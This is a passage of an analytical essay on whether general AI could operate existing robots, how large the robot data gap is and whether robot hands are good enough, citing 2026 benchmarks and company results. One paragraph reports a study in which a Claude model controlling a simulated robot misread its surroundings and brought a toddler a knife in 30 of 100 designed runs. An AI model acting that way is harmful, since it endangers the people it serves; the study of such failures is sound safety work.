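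History alone can't settle the matter, because people extrapolate from it in different ways. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes about AI's future rest largely on beliefs about how technology changes, and only partly on technical facts. It gives examples of forecasts that were too low and too high. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of claims that technology grows exponentially without limit, fitted a levelling-off curve to internet use and expected it to stabilise at around 72 per cent. In the United States it is now about 92 per cent. A century earlier, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

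The objection about superintelligence applies less to Lee's estimate than to his examples, because he starts counting from a working prototype and so leaves out many of the years that Waymo spent on its software. The years he counts are for manufacturing, lowering costs and making repairs easy. Superintelligent engineers could shorten those as well, perhaps by designing a joint that a technician can swap in minutes, but Lee doesn't estimate by how much, and the number can't be worked out from the history of delivery robots and taxis. He says that if cheap, reliable humanoids start to multiply rapidly, even with poor hands, he will take it as a sign that he was wrong.

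## Whether a general AI could simply operate the robots that exist

Lee starts counting from a prototype that nobody has built. Existing robots might become useful much sooner if AI could operate them the way people operate machines by remote control. A comment under the Inference Magazine essay makes this argument, claiming that after an intelligence explosion "all robotics becomes no harder than teleoperated robotics". It has three premises:

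1. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar teleoperated robot in hours.
2. A superintelligence could learn at least as fast.
3. Existing robot bodies can do a lot of useful work when someone skilled operates them.

If all three are true, existing robots would become useful as soon as superintelligence arrived, without a separate breakthrough in robotics. The essay predicts that AI will do research on robot algorithms, which requires slow and expensive physical tests. The commenter thinks AI could skip most of that and pilot the robots directly.

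### What people can do through a robot

Existing robots are more capable than their usual software suggests. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded people doing 18 tasks with three types of two-armed robot. The operators moved a matching pair of arms, and the robot copied them. They made 1,800 recordings totalling 17.91 hours, or about 36 seconds each. The researchers checked that the operators had completed the task in each recording, so the recordings show that the arms can do all 18 tasks, but not how often people failed.

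The equipment can be cheap. *Building a robotics research setup that lives next to my desk* (Plappert, 2026) shows an operator setting up a chessboard with an industrial arm and two cameras. The setup cost less than €5,000, excluding tax and computing, about a tenth as much as the one Plappert used at OpenAI around 2019. With a person controlling it, a cheap arm can now do the job that Moravec thought a 1991 robot would have done unreliably.

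Karol Hausman of the robotics company Physical Intelligence makes the stronger claim, in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, that robotics has always lacked intelligence more than hardware. He says that robots could clean an entire house more than a decade ago if a person teleoperated them. His company develops AI models for robots, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Those robots might also have taken all day to clean a house once.

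Physical Intelligence's own robots are better evidence. According to Scientific American, they insert keys and spread peanut butter without force sensing. They learned from people who had teleoperated them through each task hundreds of times, so the operators must have done the tasks without force readings too.

But people are usually much slower when they work through a robot than with their bare hands. Remote jobs in nuclear plants commonly take several times as long, because the operator sees the work through a window or a camera and feels little or nothing. Companies accept similar delays in the deep sea, where divers could not work safely. Surgeons come closer to their normal speed, but they use machines designed for surgery and have trained on them for far more than a few hours. A few hours of practice may be enough to become competent with an unfamiliar robot, but probably not to become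 fast.

### Why teleoperated robots are rare

Few companies operate robots by remote control, even in countries where labour is expensive, which seems odd if robots are so capable when operated this way. Binder's explanation is that the company still has to pay the operator, but this can't be the only reason, because the operator could live in a country where wages are much lower.

Slowness helps explain the rest. Suppose a $30,000 robot replaces labour worth $30 an hour, but works at a third of a person's speed, and its remote operator earns $5 an hour. In an eight-hour day the robot does $80 worth of work and the operator costs $40, so the robot would take 750 working days, or about three years, to earn back its price, even if it never needed repairs.

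An AI could make the same slow robot a good investment. If the AI cost $1 an hour and ran the robot around the clock, the robot would do $240 worth of work a day for $24 and repay its price in less than five months. The rarity of teleoperated robots is therefore weak evidence that AI-operated ones would fail. But whether the robot is worth buying depends heavily on the cost of running the AI. Todd thinks this could be $10 an hour at first. The AI would then cost $240 a day, as much as the work is worth, and the robot would never pay for itself.

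### What a few hours of practice leave out

Someone who learns to use a robot in an afternoon has already spent decades moving their own body. They know that a full mug is heavier than an empty one, that cloth folds, and that a wet plate slips, so they only have to learn how the robot's arms differ from their own. An AI without that background would have more to learn, even if it learned faster.

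The commenter replies that if AI couldn't operate robots substantially better than people can, no true intelligence explosion would have happened. That is a reasonable definition, but like Binder's definition of AGI, it might exclude AI that most people already found astonishing.

Current models also don't practise as people do. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested models at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In one simulated test, a model had to use a map of a hallway to write out all of a robot dog's movements in advance. A few practice runs helped on an easy course, but on a harder one the two strongest Claude models tested never succeeded, even after twenty practice runs. In a separate test with a robot arm, deleting most of a model's record of its earlier actions usually made little difference, which suggests that it was learning mainly from its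 last few steps.

A superintelligence might not have this weakness, but these results are a reason not to assume that good reasoning alone would let an AI learn to use any robot in an afternoon.

### Slow planners and fast controllers

AI also responds too slowly to control some robots directly. Berman and colleagues estimate that keeping a legged robot upright requires about 83 commands a second. The models they tested took 2.5 to 5 seconds to give each command, which is 200 to 400 times too slow.

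Faster models would close only a small part of that gap. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces a fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as fast. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports robot agents that succeeded more often while using 65 per cent fewer tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If both improvements applied to the same model, and its delay shrank in proportion, it would respond only about seven times as fast.

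People couldn't make 83 separate decisions a second either. Someone who steers a robot dog with a joystick decides where it should go and leaves the balancing to its controller. An AI can also act as a slow planner, choosing each movement and leaving a fast controller to turn it into a stream of motor commands.

A Mars rover is an extreme example of this arrangement. Radio signals take minutes to reach it, so people on Earth plan a route and the rover controls its own wheels. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Claude planned one of these routes in the past year.

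How much delay matters depends on the job. In 2001, surgeons in New York removed a gallbladder from a patient in Strasbourg, with a delay of about 0.15 seconds between moving their hands and seeing the result. With a five-second delay, they could still have made one small movement at a time, but could not have reacted to sudden bleeding. Similarly, a robot arm bolted to a table can wait safely while an AI thinks about how to pick up a glass, but it can't catch one that is already falling.

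A general model can sometimes write the fast controller itself. In a pilot study described in *VICTR* (2026), OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that sent target positions to a pair of real robot arms 30 times a second and enforced safety stops. Astra then planned the work in chunks of one to three seconds. The researchers judged it a capable planner but found that models made for robots were still better at carrying out the movements.

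### General models at the controls

In August 2025, Anthropic's best model, Claude Opus 4.1, could not connect to a robot dog without human help. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the test less than a year later with Claude Opus 4.7. Working alone, it completed every task that the human teams had completed, about 20 times faster than the fastest team.

The people on those teams were not robotics experts, and much of the work was programming, such as connecting to the cameras and tracking the dog's path. Opus 4.7 still failed to nudge a ball gently to the right spot, according to InternetUA's *Claude перевершив людей у керуванні робопсом* (2026). So its speed is good evidence that AI can set up an unfamiliar robot, but not that AI can handle objects well.

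Berman and colleagues tested handling more directly by asking models to control a simulated arm in kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. They paused the simulator while each model thought, so slow responses could not cause a failure. Even so, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in only 5.5 per cent of its attempts, and several others never succeeded.

Some of the difficulty came from judging where things were. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6 to 32 per cent when it had a cursor that could identify an object and measure its distance. Controlling legs was harder still, and no model could get a simulated humanoid up from the floor.

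The models did much better when MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model trained on robot data, proposed the arm's movements for them to accept or change. But they all did worse than MolmoAct alone on standard tasks, partly because some, including Mythos Preview, changed good proposals. Mythos Preview sometimes succeeded on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all. General knowledge was therefore most useful when the specialised model lacked suitable training.

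#### GPT-6 Astra

The next large improvement came within months. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks, with 50 attempts at each. Astra used images from three cameras to choose where each hand should go, and ordinary geometry software worked out the joint movements. It averaged 22.48 per cent, ahead of all 40 specialised robot models on the public leaderboard, the best of which averaged 19.34 per cent.

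GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, achieved only 0.88 per cent with the same software, so the improvement came from the model rather than the connection to the robot. The comparison with the specialised models is less well controlled, because only Astra received a written description of each task and its scoring stages.

Astra's average also hides huge differences between tasks. It succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts at pushing a T-shaped block into place, which the specialised models almost never did. But it never completed a mahjong task that one specialised model completed 90 per cent of the time, even though it could pick out the correct tile. In another task, it knocked over a tower of blocks while reaching for the next one.

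Results on real robots were similar. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that Astra could reliably pick up objects and put them down, but its overall success rate was 40 per cent and it failed some tasks entirely. In simulated tasks that required it to align and rotate objects precisely, it succeeded 11.1 per cent of the time. Unsafe movements also damaged equipment in the hardware tests by Zhang and colleagues.

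#### Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's two-part system

Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic reported "substantial progress on robotics evaluations". The Chinese news report *刚被判“死刑”的具身模型，被谷歌救了？* (易, 2026) gives Fable 5.2's average on RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks as 64.9 per cent, against 29.8 per cent for Astra. Astra averaged only 22.48 and 26.92 per cent in the two academic studies, so the test setup can change a score by several points, but that is far too little to explain a lead of 35 points.

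Fable 5.2 has also controlled a real robot that unscrewed bottle caps, solved a Rubik's cube and drew pictures, according to 易. Those demonstrations don't show how often it succeeds at such tasks. In simulation, it still failed more than a third of the time.

Google has kept the planner separate from the controller. Its Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, is a model for planning and for reasoning about physical surroundings. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) emphasise the model's understanding of video, use of tools and ability to coordinate several robots, which are mainly planning skills.

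In November, Google reported a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants that used one model to interpret the work and another, trained for robots, to move the arms and hands. Apollo 2 humanoids sorted car parts there with a 96 per cent success rate. 易 points out that Google has not disclosed how many attempts the robots made, how often people had to intervene, or how the robots' pace compared with that of human workers. If a robot handled one part every 30 seconds at that success rate, it would fail about every twelve minutes.

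| Test | Robot and work | Success rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berman and colleagues | One simulated arm, kitchen tasks | 0 to 5.5%, depending on the model | Much higher with MolmoAct's help |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two simulated arms, 42 tasks | 22.48% (Astra) | 19.34% for the best specialised model |
| Zhou and colleagues | Real arms, simple and constrained tasks | 40% (Astra) | 11.1% on simulated tasks needing precise geometry |
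| 易 | Two simulated arms, 42 tasks | 64.9% (Fable 5.2) | 29.8% for Astra |
| 易 | Apollo 2 humanoids, sorting car parts | 96% (Google's two-part system) | No figure for human workers |

### How far general ability carries over

These results show that general ability carries over to physical control much more than it did a year ago. InternetUA reports that Anthropic regards Claude's progress in robotics as a by-product of making its language models more capable, without special algorithms for controlling hardware. The evidence for Astra is slightly less clear because, although Zhang and colleagues did not train it on robot data, OpenAI may have included some in its original training.

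General AI's understanding has carried over to robots better than its control of movement. RoboDojo includes tasks whose exact goals don't appear in the training data it supplies. Astra succeeded in 31 per cent of attempts at these, while none of the nine best specialised models reached 5 per cent. On tasks that demanded precision, Astra succeeded in 4 per cent of attempts and the best of those models in about 20 per cent. An AI like this could probably work out what an unfamiliar kitchen job required, but might not move precisely enough to do it without breaking a plate.

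A model that understands a situation described in text may still misread it through a camera. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then in control of a simulated robot. In the written scenarios, the models almost always behaved helpfully and safely. When controlling the robot, they often misread their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the results don't show how often such failures would happen in a home.

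The commenter's argument is therefore strongest for slow work that tolerates mistakes and can be done with existing robot arms. An AI that could learn precise movement as well as it now learns programming could start doing such work without a new kind of robot. The trend from GPT-5.5 to Fable 5.2 makes it quite plausible that AI will learn movement this well before superintelligence arrives. If so, the problem of controlling robots would add little or nothing to the wait for them after superintelligence.

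A general AI that could operate existing robots would not immediately create a large new workforce. Most industrial robots are already in use, and many are bolted to the floor beside the machines they serve. Better control could make some of them more flexible, but it wouldn't let them do work elsewhere, such as repairing power lines.

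## How much physical experience robots need, and how fast it can be gathered

GPT-6 Astra often worked out what an unfamiliar task required and then moved too clumsily to do it. Engineers usually teach precise movement by training a model on recordings of physical work, but such recordings are scarce compared with the text and images that companies use to train language models. This shortfall is called the robot data gap. If a superintelligence needed as much physical data as today's methods seem to, people might spend years collecting it before robots became generally useful.

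### How a robot model learns to move

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in April 2026, is a vision-language-action model. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, it combines a language model of four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and an "action expert" of 860 million, which produces the robot's movements.

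Suppose we record an operator using a remote-controlled robot to fold a towel. At each moment, the recording contains the camera images, the joint positions and the operator's next movement. During training, the model receives the images and joint positions and predicts the movement. If the gripper moved ten millimetres and the model predicted eight, a program adjusts the model's parameters so that the prediction would have been slightly closer. Each adjustment is called a gradient step. Engineers usually pretrain the model on a wide range of recordings, then fine-tune it with more steps on recordings of the particular job they want it to do.

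Language models learn in a similar way, by predicting the next piece of a text. But people had already put trillions of words online. Text is also what a language model has to produce, whereas a video of someone folding a towel doesn't include the motor commands a robot would need to do the same. Industrial robots do generate commands, but companies save little of this data, as the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) explains in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*. Most of it would be repetitive anyway, because these robots do jobs such as welding the same part all day.

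### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the material used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperation data reported by August 2025 contained about one year of recordings. If collection continued at one year of data per year, robot data would take 100,000 years to catch up.

His first figure is easy to reproduce for text. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens has received roughly 11 trillion words. Someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would finish them in about 89,000 years.

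But an hour of reading isn't obviously equivalent to an hour of robot work. In an hour, a reader gets through 14,400 words, while a robot that records 14 joints 50 times a second produces 2.5 million numbers, as well as video. Most of those numbers barely differ from the ones just before them, though. In a UC Berkeley News interview included in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg said he expects robots to need much more data than language models because physical work is more complex. He may be right, but the conversion into years doesn't show that.

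The gap also depends on which language model is the target. GPT-3, which companies were using to write advertisements soon after its release in 2020, was trained on about 300 billion tokens. By the same conversion, that is only 1,800 years of reading.

Many robots can also record data at once. Ten thousand robots running 20 hours a day would log about 8,300 robot-years a year and fill the 100,000-year gap in 12 years. A hundred thousand robots would fill it in just over a year. Epoch AI estimates that factories make about 570,000 robotic arms a year, so even the larger fleet is feasible.

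Having people operate all 10,000 robots would take 25,000 eight-hour shifts a day. At $5 an hour, wages for the whole gap of 876 million hours would be about $4.4 billion, less than a third of what Waymo raised in one funding round. Variety would be harder to get than hours, because robots that folded the same towels on the same tables for 12 years would mostly record near-copies of the same movements.

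### Simulation and video

Simulation could supply enormously varied experience without any physical robots. It already works well for teaching robots to walk, fly and do backflips, according to Goldberg, but it is known to be unreliable for teaching them to handle objects. When a gripper touches an object, both deform slightly, and the friction between them depends on microscopic details of their surfaces. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

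AI can also generate artificial recordings from a few real ones. NVIDIA's *R²D²* describes such a system, which the company used to develop a humanoid model in 36 hours instead of spending months collecting data by hand. Smarter AI would probably speed up simulation more than any other source of robot experience, since improving a simulator is largely software work. Engineers would still need to check the simulator's predictions against real objects, particularly soft or slippery ones.

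Video needs no further collection. Goldberg estimates that YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of it, or a third of the gap. But it is hard to recover exact finger movements in three dimensions from a flat picture, and he doesn't expect computer vision to solve this in the foreseeable future. Video also doesn't show how hard someone is gripping.

A superintelligence might infer much more from the same videos, and it could start immediately. There are early signs that better models do this. NVIDIA reports that pretraining on more than 181,000 internet videos improved performance by 6.22 per cent, and Physical Intelligence has studied how its models become able to transfer skills from human video to robots as they grow.

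### Recording people directly

The company Generalist avoids some of the problems with video by giving people wearable pincers that record their movements while they work. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, reports 270,000 hours of recordings from homes, warehouses and workplaces, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. That is about 31 years of data. Three months earlier, Goldberg had put the largest teleoperation dataset at one year. By April 2026, Generalist had over 500,000 hours, or 57 years.

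Generalist announced in November that robotics was "no longer limited by data". But at 10,000 hours a week, it would take nearly 1,700 years to collect the 100,000 years of data in Goldberg's measure. If its collection rate doubled every year, it would take about eleven years.

This method needs far fewer robots than teleoperation, but it still needs many people. 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (2026) quotes an estimate by Ding Yan, a technology chief at a Chinese robotics company, that collecting 270,000 hours would take about 1,000 people between half a year and a year. That is only one or two hours of recordings per person per working day, so he evidently expects much of their time to produce nothing usable.

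AI could tell people which tasks to record next, but it couldn't make them work much faster. It could help more by organising a very large number of people to record. If a million workers each recorded one hour a day during their ordinary jobs, they would fill the gap in about two and a half years.

### Levine's objection to substitute data

Simulations, videos and wearable pincers provide substitutes for recordings of a robot at work. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argues in his essay *Sporks of AGI* that such data can supplement real robot data but can't replace it. He likens the substitutes to a spork, which does the job of neither a spoon nor a fork well.

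He reasons that any substitute resembles real robot work in only some respects. As models become more capable, they get better at telling the two apart, so less of what they learn from the substitute carries over to real work. Engineers could hide the differences, for example by editing human hands out of a video, but this would also remove information that a capable model could use.

One reader replied in the comments that tennis players can develop most of their skill in drills and then move on to real opponents. By analogy, what matters for robots is how much real data they need after training on other data. Generalist's GEN-1 model was pretrained without robot data and then needed about an hour of it to learn each simple job. This supports Levine's claim that real data is still necessary, though these jobs needed very little of it.

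Physical Intelligence's experience with π0.7 supports his warning about hiding differences. The model learned from recordings from many kinds of robot, from people and from robots acting on their own. Physical Intelligence found that merging these recordings gave poor results, and that the model did much better when its training prompts included more context about each one.

### Teleoperation and robots at paid work

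Teleoperation avoids the problem of substitutes by recording the exact commands that moved a real robot. But the work is tedious, and Goldberg points out that eight hours of it produce just eight hours of data. Operators also tend to move slowly and awkwardly, as Generalist notes, and a model trained on their movements may do the same.

Smarter AI can't make those eight hours pass faster, but it could replace the operators if general models became good enough at piloting robots. The robots could then practise day and night without operators' wages to pay, and the models could learn from the successful attempts.

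Robots that do paid work can collect data at little extra cost. *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025) reports that parcel-sorting robots from Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, have recorded 200,000 hours of data while sorting 100 million parcels, or about seven seconds per parcel. This took four years, but a fleet of 10,000 robots would record as many hours in a day.

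Ambi's data covers a narrow range of work, but it helped the company move from sorting parcels to stacking them, quite a different skill. Data from paid work can also improve a more general model. Physical Intelligence added recordings from the company Weave's laundry robots to its pretraining data. Repeated missed grasps per load then fell by 42 per cent, and people had to intervene half as often.

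Robots can gather data while they work, but nobody will use a general-purpose robot until it works reasonably well. Goldberg proposes solving this with "good old-fashioned engineering", in which programmers use geometry and physics to make a robot reliable at one job. The robot can then do useful work while collecting data for related jobs. Smarter AI would help a great deal, because it could write those programs and make robots worth using sooner. After that, the amount of data would depend mostly on how many robots were at work.

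Levine also expects robots to improve through use, but he is much more optimistic than Goldberg about how soon they will be capable. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he gave 2030 as his median estimate for robots that can run a household entirely by themselves. Goldberg told UC Berkeley News in 2025 that humanoid butlers and surgeons would not arrive within ten years.

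### What current models do with their data

Recent results suggest that more pretraining sharply reduces the data a robot needs for each new task. Generalist tested GEN-0 on 16 sets of tasks, including building with Lego and packing fast food. Its error in predicting movements fell as the amount of pretraining data rose, roughly following the formula

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the amount of pretraining data, L is the error after fine-tuning, and D_c and α are constants for the particular tasks. The practical meaning depends heavily on α. If α is 0.5, four times as much data halves the error, but if α is 0.1, halving it takes about a thousand times as much.

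The curve doesn't directly show how often a robot will succeed, since one slightly wrong movement can ruin a whole task. But success rates on real robots also rose with more pretraining. Models had to be large enough to keep benefiting from more data: those with one billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with six or seven billion kept learning. Generalist also found that the quality and diversity of its data mattered more than the volume, so counting only hours, as the fleet calculation does, can be misleading.

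GEN-1 followed in April 2026. On three tasks (servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones), the average success rate was 19 per cent for a model without pretraining, 64 per cent for GEN-0 and 99 per cent for GEN-1. GEN-1 folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier systems. Generalist says that GEN-1 can't reach 99 per cent on every task tried, and that some jobs would require a higher success rate.

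By August, the emphasis had shifted to learning new tasks quickly. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes showing the model a single recording, 3 to 12 seconds long, of a person or robot doing a task such as opening a jar. The model then attempted the task without further training, and succeeded 59 per cent of the time across ten simple tasks. Its success rate rose to 83 per cent after ten gradient steps on five minutes of recordings. Generalist had been pretraining the model for more than eight months and could not yet see where the improvement would level off.

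GEN-1.5 could also learn what to do with a real robot from a recording made entirely in a simulator, although its pretraining included no simulated data. A simulator may be good enough to show a robot which task to do even if it is too inaccurate to teach it how to grip.

Google's models have also become quicker to adapt to new bodies. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a family of models released in July. One controls an entire humanoid, including a five-fingered hand with 22 independent movements that can tie knots and seal a plastic bag. Another can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within a few hours, usually from fewer than 200 examples. Parada acknowledges that the humanoid still needs to move faster.

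Google released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November and tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying bows and transferring liquids with a pipette. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success rates were 30 to 100 per cent higher than an earlier model's, and the robots worked 20 to 30 per cent faster. Success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0 to 93 per cent, and at taking down a hanging cup from 29 to 75 per cent. But the robot swept rubbish into a dustpan only 52 per cent of the time.

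The Mercedes-Benz trial, in which robots succeeded 96 per cent of the time, used this model on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that the humanoids picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed.

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 can combine skills from different recordings. According to Live in the Future, it cooked a sweet potato in an air fryer, although only two recordings in its training data included an air fryer and neither involved cooking. It also folded T-shirts with a type of robot it had no laundry data for. ForkLog's *Former Google Engineers Unveil AI for Robots with Untrained Skills* compares the result to the work of operators with hundreds of hours of teleoperation experience.

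| Model | Data for the new task or robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-1 | About 1 hour of robot data | 99% success on three simple tasks |
| GEN-1.5 | 5 minutes, about 50 demonstrations | 83% on ten simple tasks |
| GEN-1.5 | One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds | 59% on the same tasks |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | Usually under 200 examples | Adapts to a new two-armed robot |
| π0.7 | No laundry data from that robot | Folds T-shirts about as well as experienced operators |

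Turning such results into a working business still takes a lot of effort. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets other companies adapt its latest models. The companies record demonstrations, train the model, test it, and use its failures to decide what to record next. One of them needed four days to get a robot to smooth the edges of parts used in its own assembly. Another has a wheel loader, with nobody in the cab, filling dump trucks on a commercial site. But Physical Intelligence says that construction, surgery and warehouse automation would each require an entire company. Physical Intelligence had no revenue when Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, reported on its fundraising in October.

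### Whether a superintelligence would need so much practice

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed doubts that an AI could become superintelligent at most things without practising them in the real world. He thinks that AI becomes good at what it can practise, and that for most tasks the available text only describes the work. Training on that text is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. His argument is about AI in general and mentions robots only in passing, but it applies naturally to them.

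Learning more efficiently from each example wouldn't help if there were no relevant examples. Reed doesn't think simulation would solve the problem either, because an AI in a data centre couldn't tell whether its simulated practice was making it better at the real task. He concludes that superintelligence in most fields will come only after companies have used AI throughout the economy and collected data from its use. If that is true of physical work too, robots would do much of their practising before superintelligence arrived, which would shorten the wait afterwards.

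The usual reply is that a superintelligence would need far fewer examples than current models. People show that this is possible. A 20-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours and can learn most manual jobs. Generalist already has more than four times as many hours of recordings. Ten thousand robots could log 117,000 hours in half a day.

This comparison suggests that the figure of 100,000 years reflects how inefficiently current models learn more than how much experience physical work requires. It is a little too favorable to the robots, though. As Moravec pointed out, evolution prepared people's brains for movement, and children choose what to try next after seeing what happened last time. Ten thousand robots trying something at once can't learn from one another's mistakes until the attempt is over.

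Reed also considers whether AI could invent a much better way of learning and pick up everything else after leaving the data centre. He replies that it would need a varied set of real problems to test the new method. This is a serious difficulty for his examples, such as winning an election, because they depend on what millions of people want. It is much less serious for robots, because physical effects such as friction may be hard to simulate but don't depend on anyone's preferences. Companies already have hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings on which to test a learning method, and anyone can check whether a shirt is folded.

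So I would expect missing data to delay robots by months or a few years after superintelligence, not by decades.

Even a robot that learned extremely well would need some physical testing, because customers want evidence that it is reliable. To be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, engineers would need roughly 30,000 attempts without a failure. If each attempt took 30 seconds, ten robots could finish in about a day. If each took a whole day, as rewiring part of a house might, the same test would take ten robots more than eight years, or 10,000 robots three days.

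## Whether robot hands and bodies are good enough, and whether AI could improve them quickly

Testing a robot's reliability also wears it out. An AI could learn every movement a job requires and still fail at the job because the robot's fingers are too weak or break within weeks. In her conversation with Lee, Cotra wonders whether robots lack good hands because nobody knows how to build them, or because somebody could do it for $100 million but nobody has found it profitable.

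### Human and robot hands in numbers

The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including roughly 1,000 at each fingertip, according to research cited in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025). In common models, the fingers and thumb have about 21 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, in total. Each finger has four because it bends at three joints and swings sideways.

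The robot hands that Inference Magazine compared with human hands now look dated. One had 17 touch sensors, and another, from Unitree, had 94. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, but a NASA robot hand could carry only 9 kilograms, and the Shadow hand, a well-known research model, only 4.

Newer hands sense far more. SharpaWave, from the company Sharpa, has over 1,000 touch-sensing pixels in each fingertip, about the number of receptors in a human fingertip. According to RoboticsTomorrow's *AI Robotmaker Sharpa Reaches Key Milestone With Mass Production* (2025), each fingertip also contains a miniature camera, and the hand has a precision of 0.005 newtons, the weight of half a gram. The robot figures below are the makers' own, from RoboticsTomorrow, heise, Honda's *Multi-Fingered Hand* and *DexRobot Showcases Humanoid Dexterous Hand With 22 Degrees of Freedom*.

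| Hand | Degrees of freedom | Touch sensors | Working life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | About 21 | About 17,000 | Decades, with self-repair |
| SharpaWave | 22, all driven | Over 1,000 per fingertip | Over 1 million grips, by design |
| Honda's research hand | 16 driven | 288 channels, plus force sensors in the fingertips | Over 450,000 test cycles |
| DexHand021 Pro | 22, of which 18 driven | Over 400 | Over 300,000 test cycles |

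Sensor counts make robot hands look somewhat better than they are. Humans have four types of touch receptor. Some respond to steady pressure and others to changes, such as the faint vibration when an object starts to slip. The receptors also cover the palm and the sides of the fingers.

Strength has improved less consistently. Unitree's newer Dex5-1 can grasp up to 3.6 kilograms, according to Robotics 24/7's *Unitree releases new Dex5-1 humanoid robot hand*. That is slightly less than the Shadow hand could carry. Honda's hand can thread a needle and press with 50 newtons at a fingertip, enough to hold up five kilograms. Humanoid.Guide's *SharpaWave* lists the SharpaWave hand's strength as 40 kilograms but its fingertip force as only "over 20 N", enough to hold up about two kilograms. The 40-kilogram figure probably refers to a load held with hooked fingers.

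The same listing prices one SharpaWave hand at $50,000, more than the entire robot costs in Binder's payback example. *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof* (Wang, 2026) reports that other hands cost far less and that competition among Chinese suppliers is pushing prices down. Engineers therefore seem able to build a hand that is sensitive, fairly strong or cheap, but they have had more trouble combining these qualities in a hand that also lasts.

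### Touch that nobody recorded

Brooks argues that today's humanoids will not become dexterous, however much money companies spend on training them. AI learned to recognise speech and images from enormous sets of examples, but engineers had already spent decades working out how to capture sound and pictures. Telephone companies, for instance, found out which parts of a voice signal a distant listener needs. Engineers have no established way to record, store or play back touch, so a company that trains robots on video leaves out information that hands depend on. When Brooks wrote, Figure and Tesla were planning to train their humanoids mainly on video.

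Some of his evidence comes from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, where a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly, failed to pick up a match that had fallen on the table, and took four times as long to light one.

The experiment shows how much touch helps, but she did light the match, with no chance to practise with numb fingers. She could, however, still feel the rest of her hand. A robot that took 28 seconds to do a seven-second job might be worth buying if it were cheap and worked all night.

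A reader of Brooks's essay mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk, and that her dexterity is very different from what factory work and nursing require. He added that without touch, nobody could reach into a bag, recognise several objects by feel and pull out the right one. Another reader suggested replacing touch with other sensors, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks said he had no objection to that, since he was criticising the plan to rely on ordinary cameras alone.

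His claim is therefore narrower than his title. Companies have begun to collect some of the missing data. The Tacta Glove has 256 touch sensors on each fingertip and records force, motion, video and temperature while people do factory work, according to The Robot Report. It covers only the fingertips so far, and a robot with differently shaped fingers would get different touch readings from the same job.

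Data on robot hands is still very scarce. Zhang Zhengtao, chairman of the Chinese hand maker Zhongke Huisi, estimates that public datasets contain about a million recordings of whole robots but only tens of thousands of real recordings of fine work with dexterous hands. He also says the industry has no mature way to control a hand with 20 or 30 degrees of freedom (杨煜, 2026, *十几万元的灵巧手寿命最多几个月*).

Brooks concludes that even minimally dexterous humanoids are more than ten years from their first profitable use. He bases this on a rule of thumb about how long robots take to go from the lab to customers, so his estimate assumes research moves at the pace of human engineers. Physical Intelligence's robots already insert keys without force sensing, which suggests that some delicate jobs need less touch sensing than he expects.

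### Getting by with worse hands

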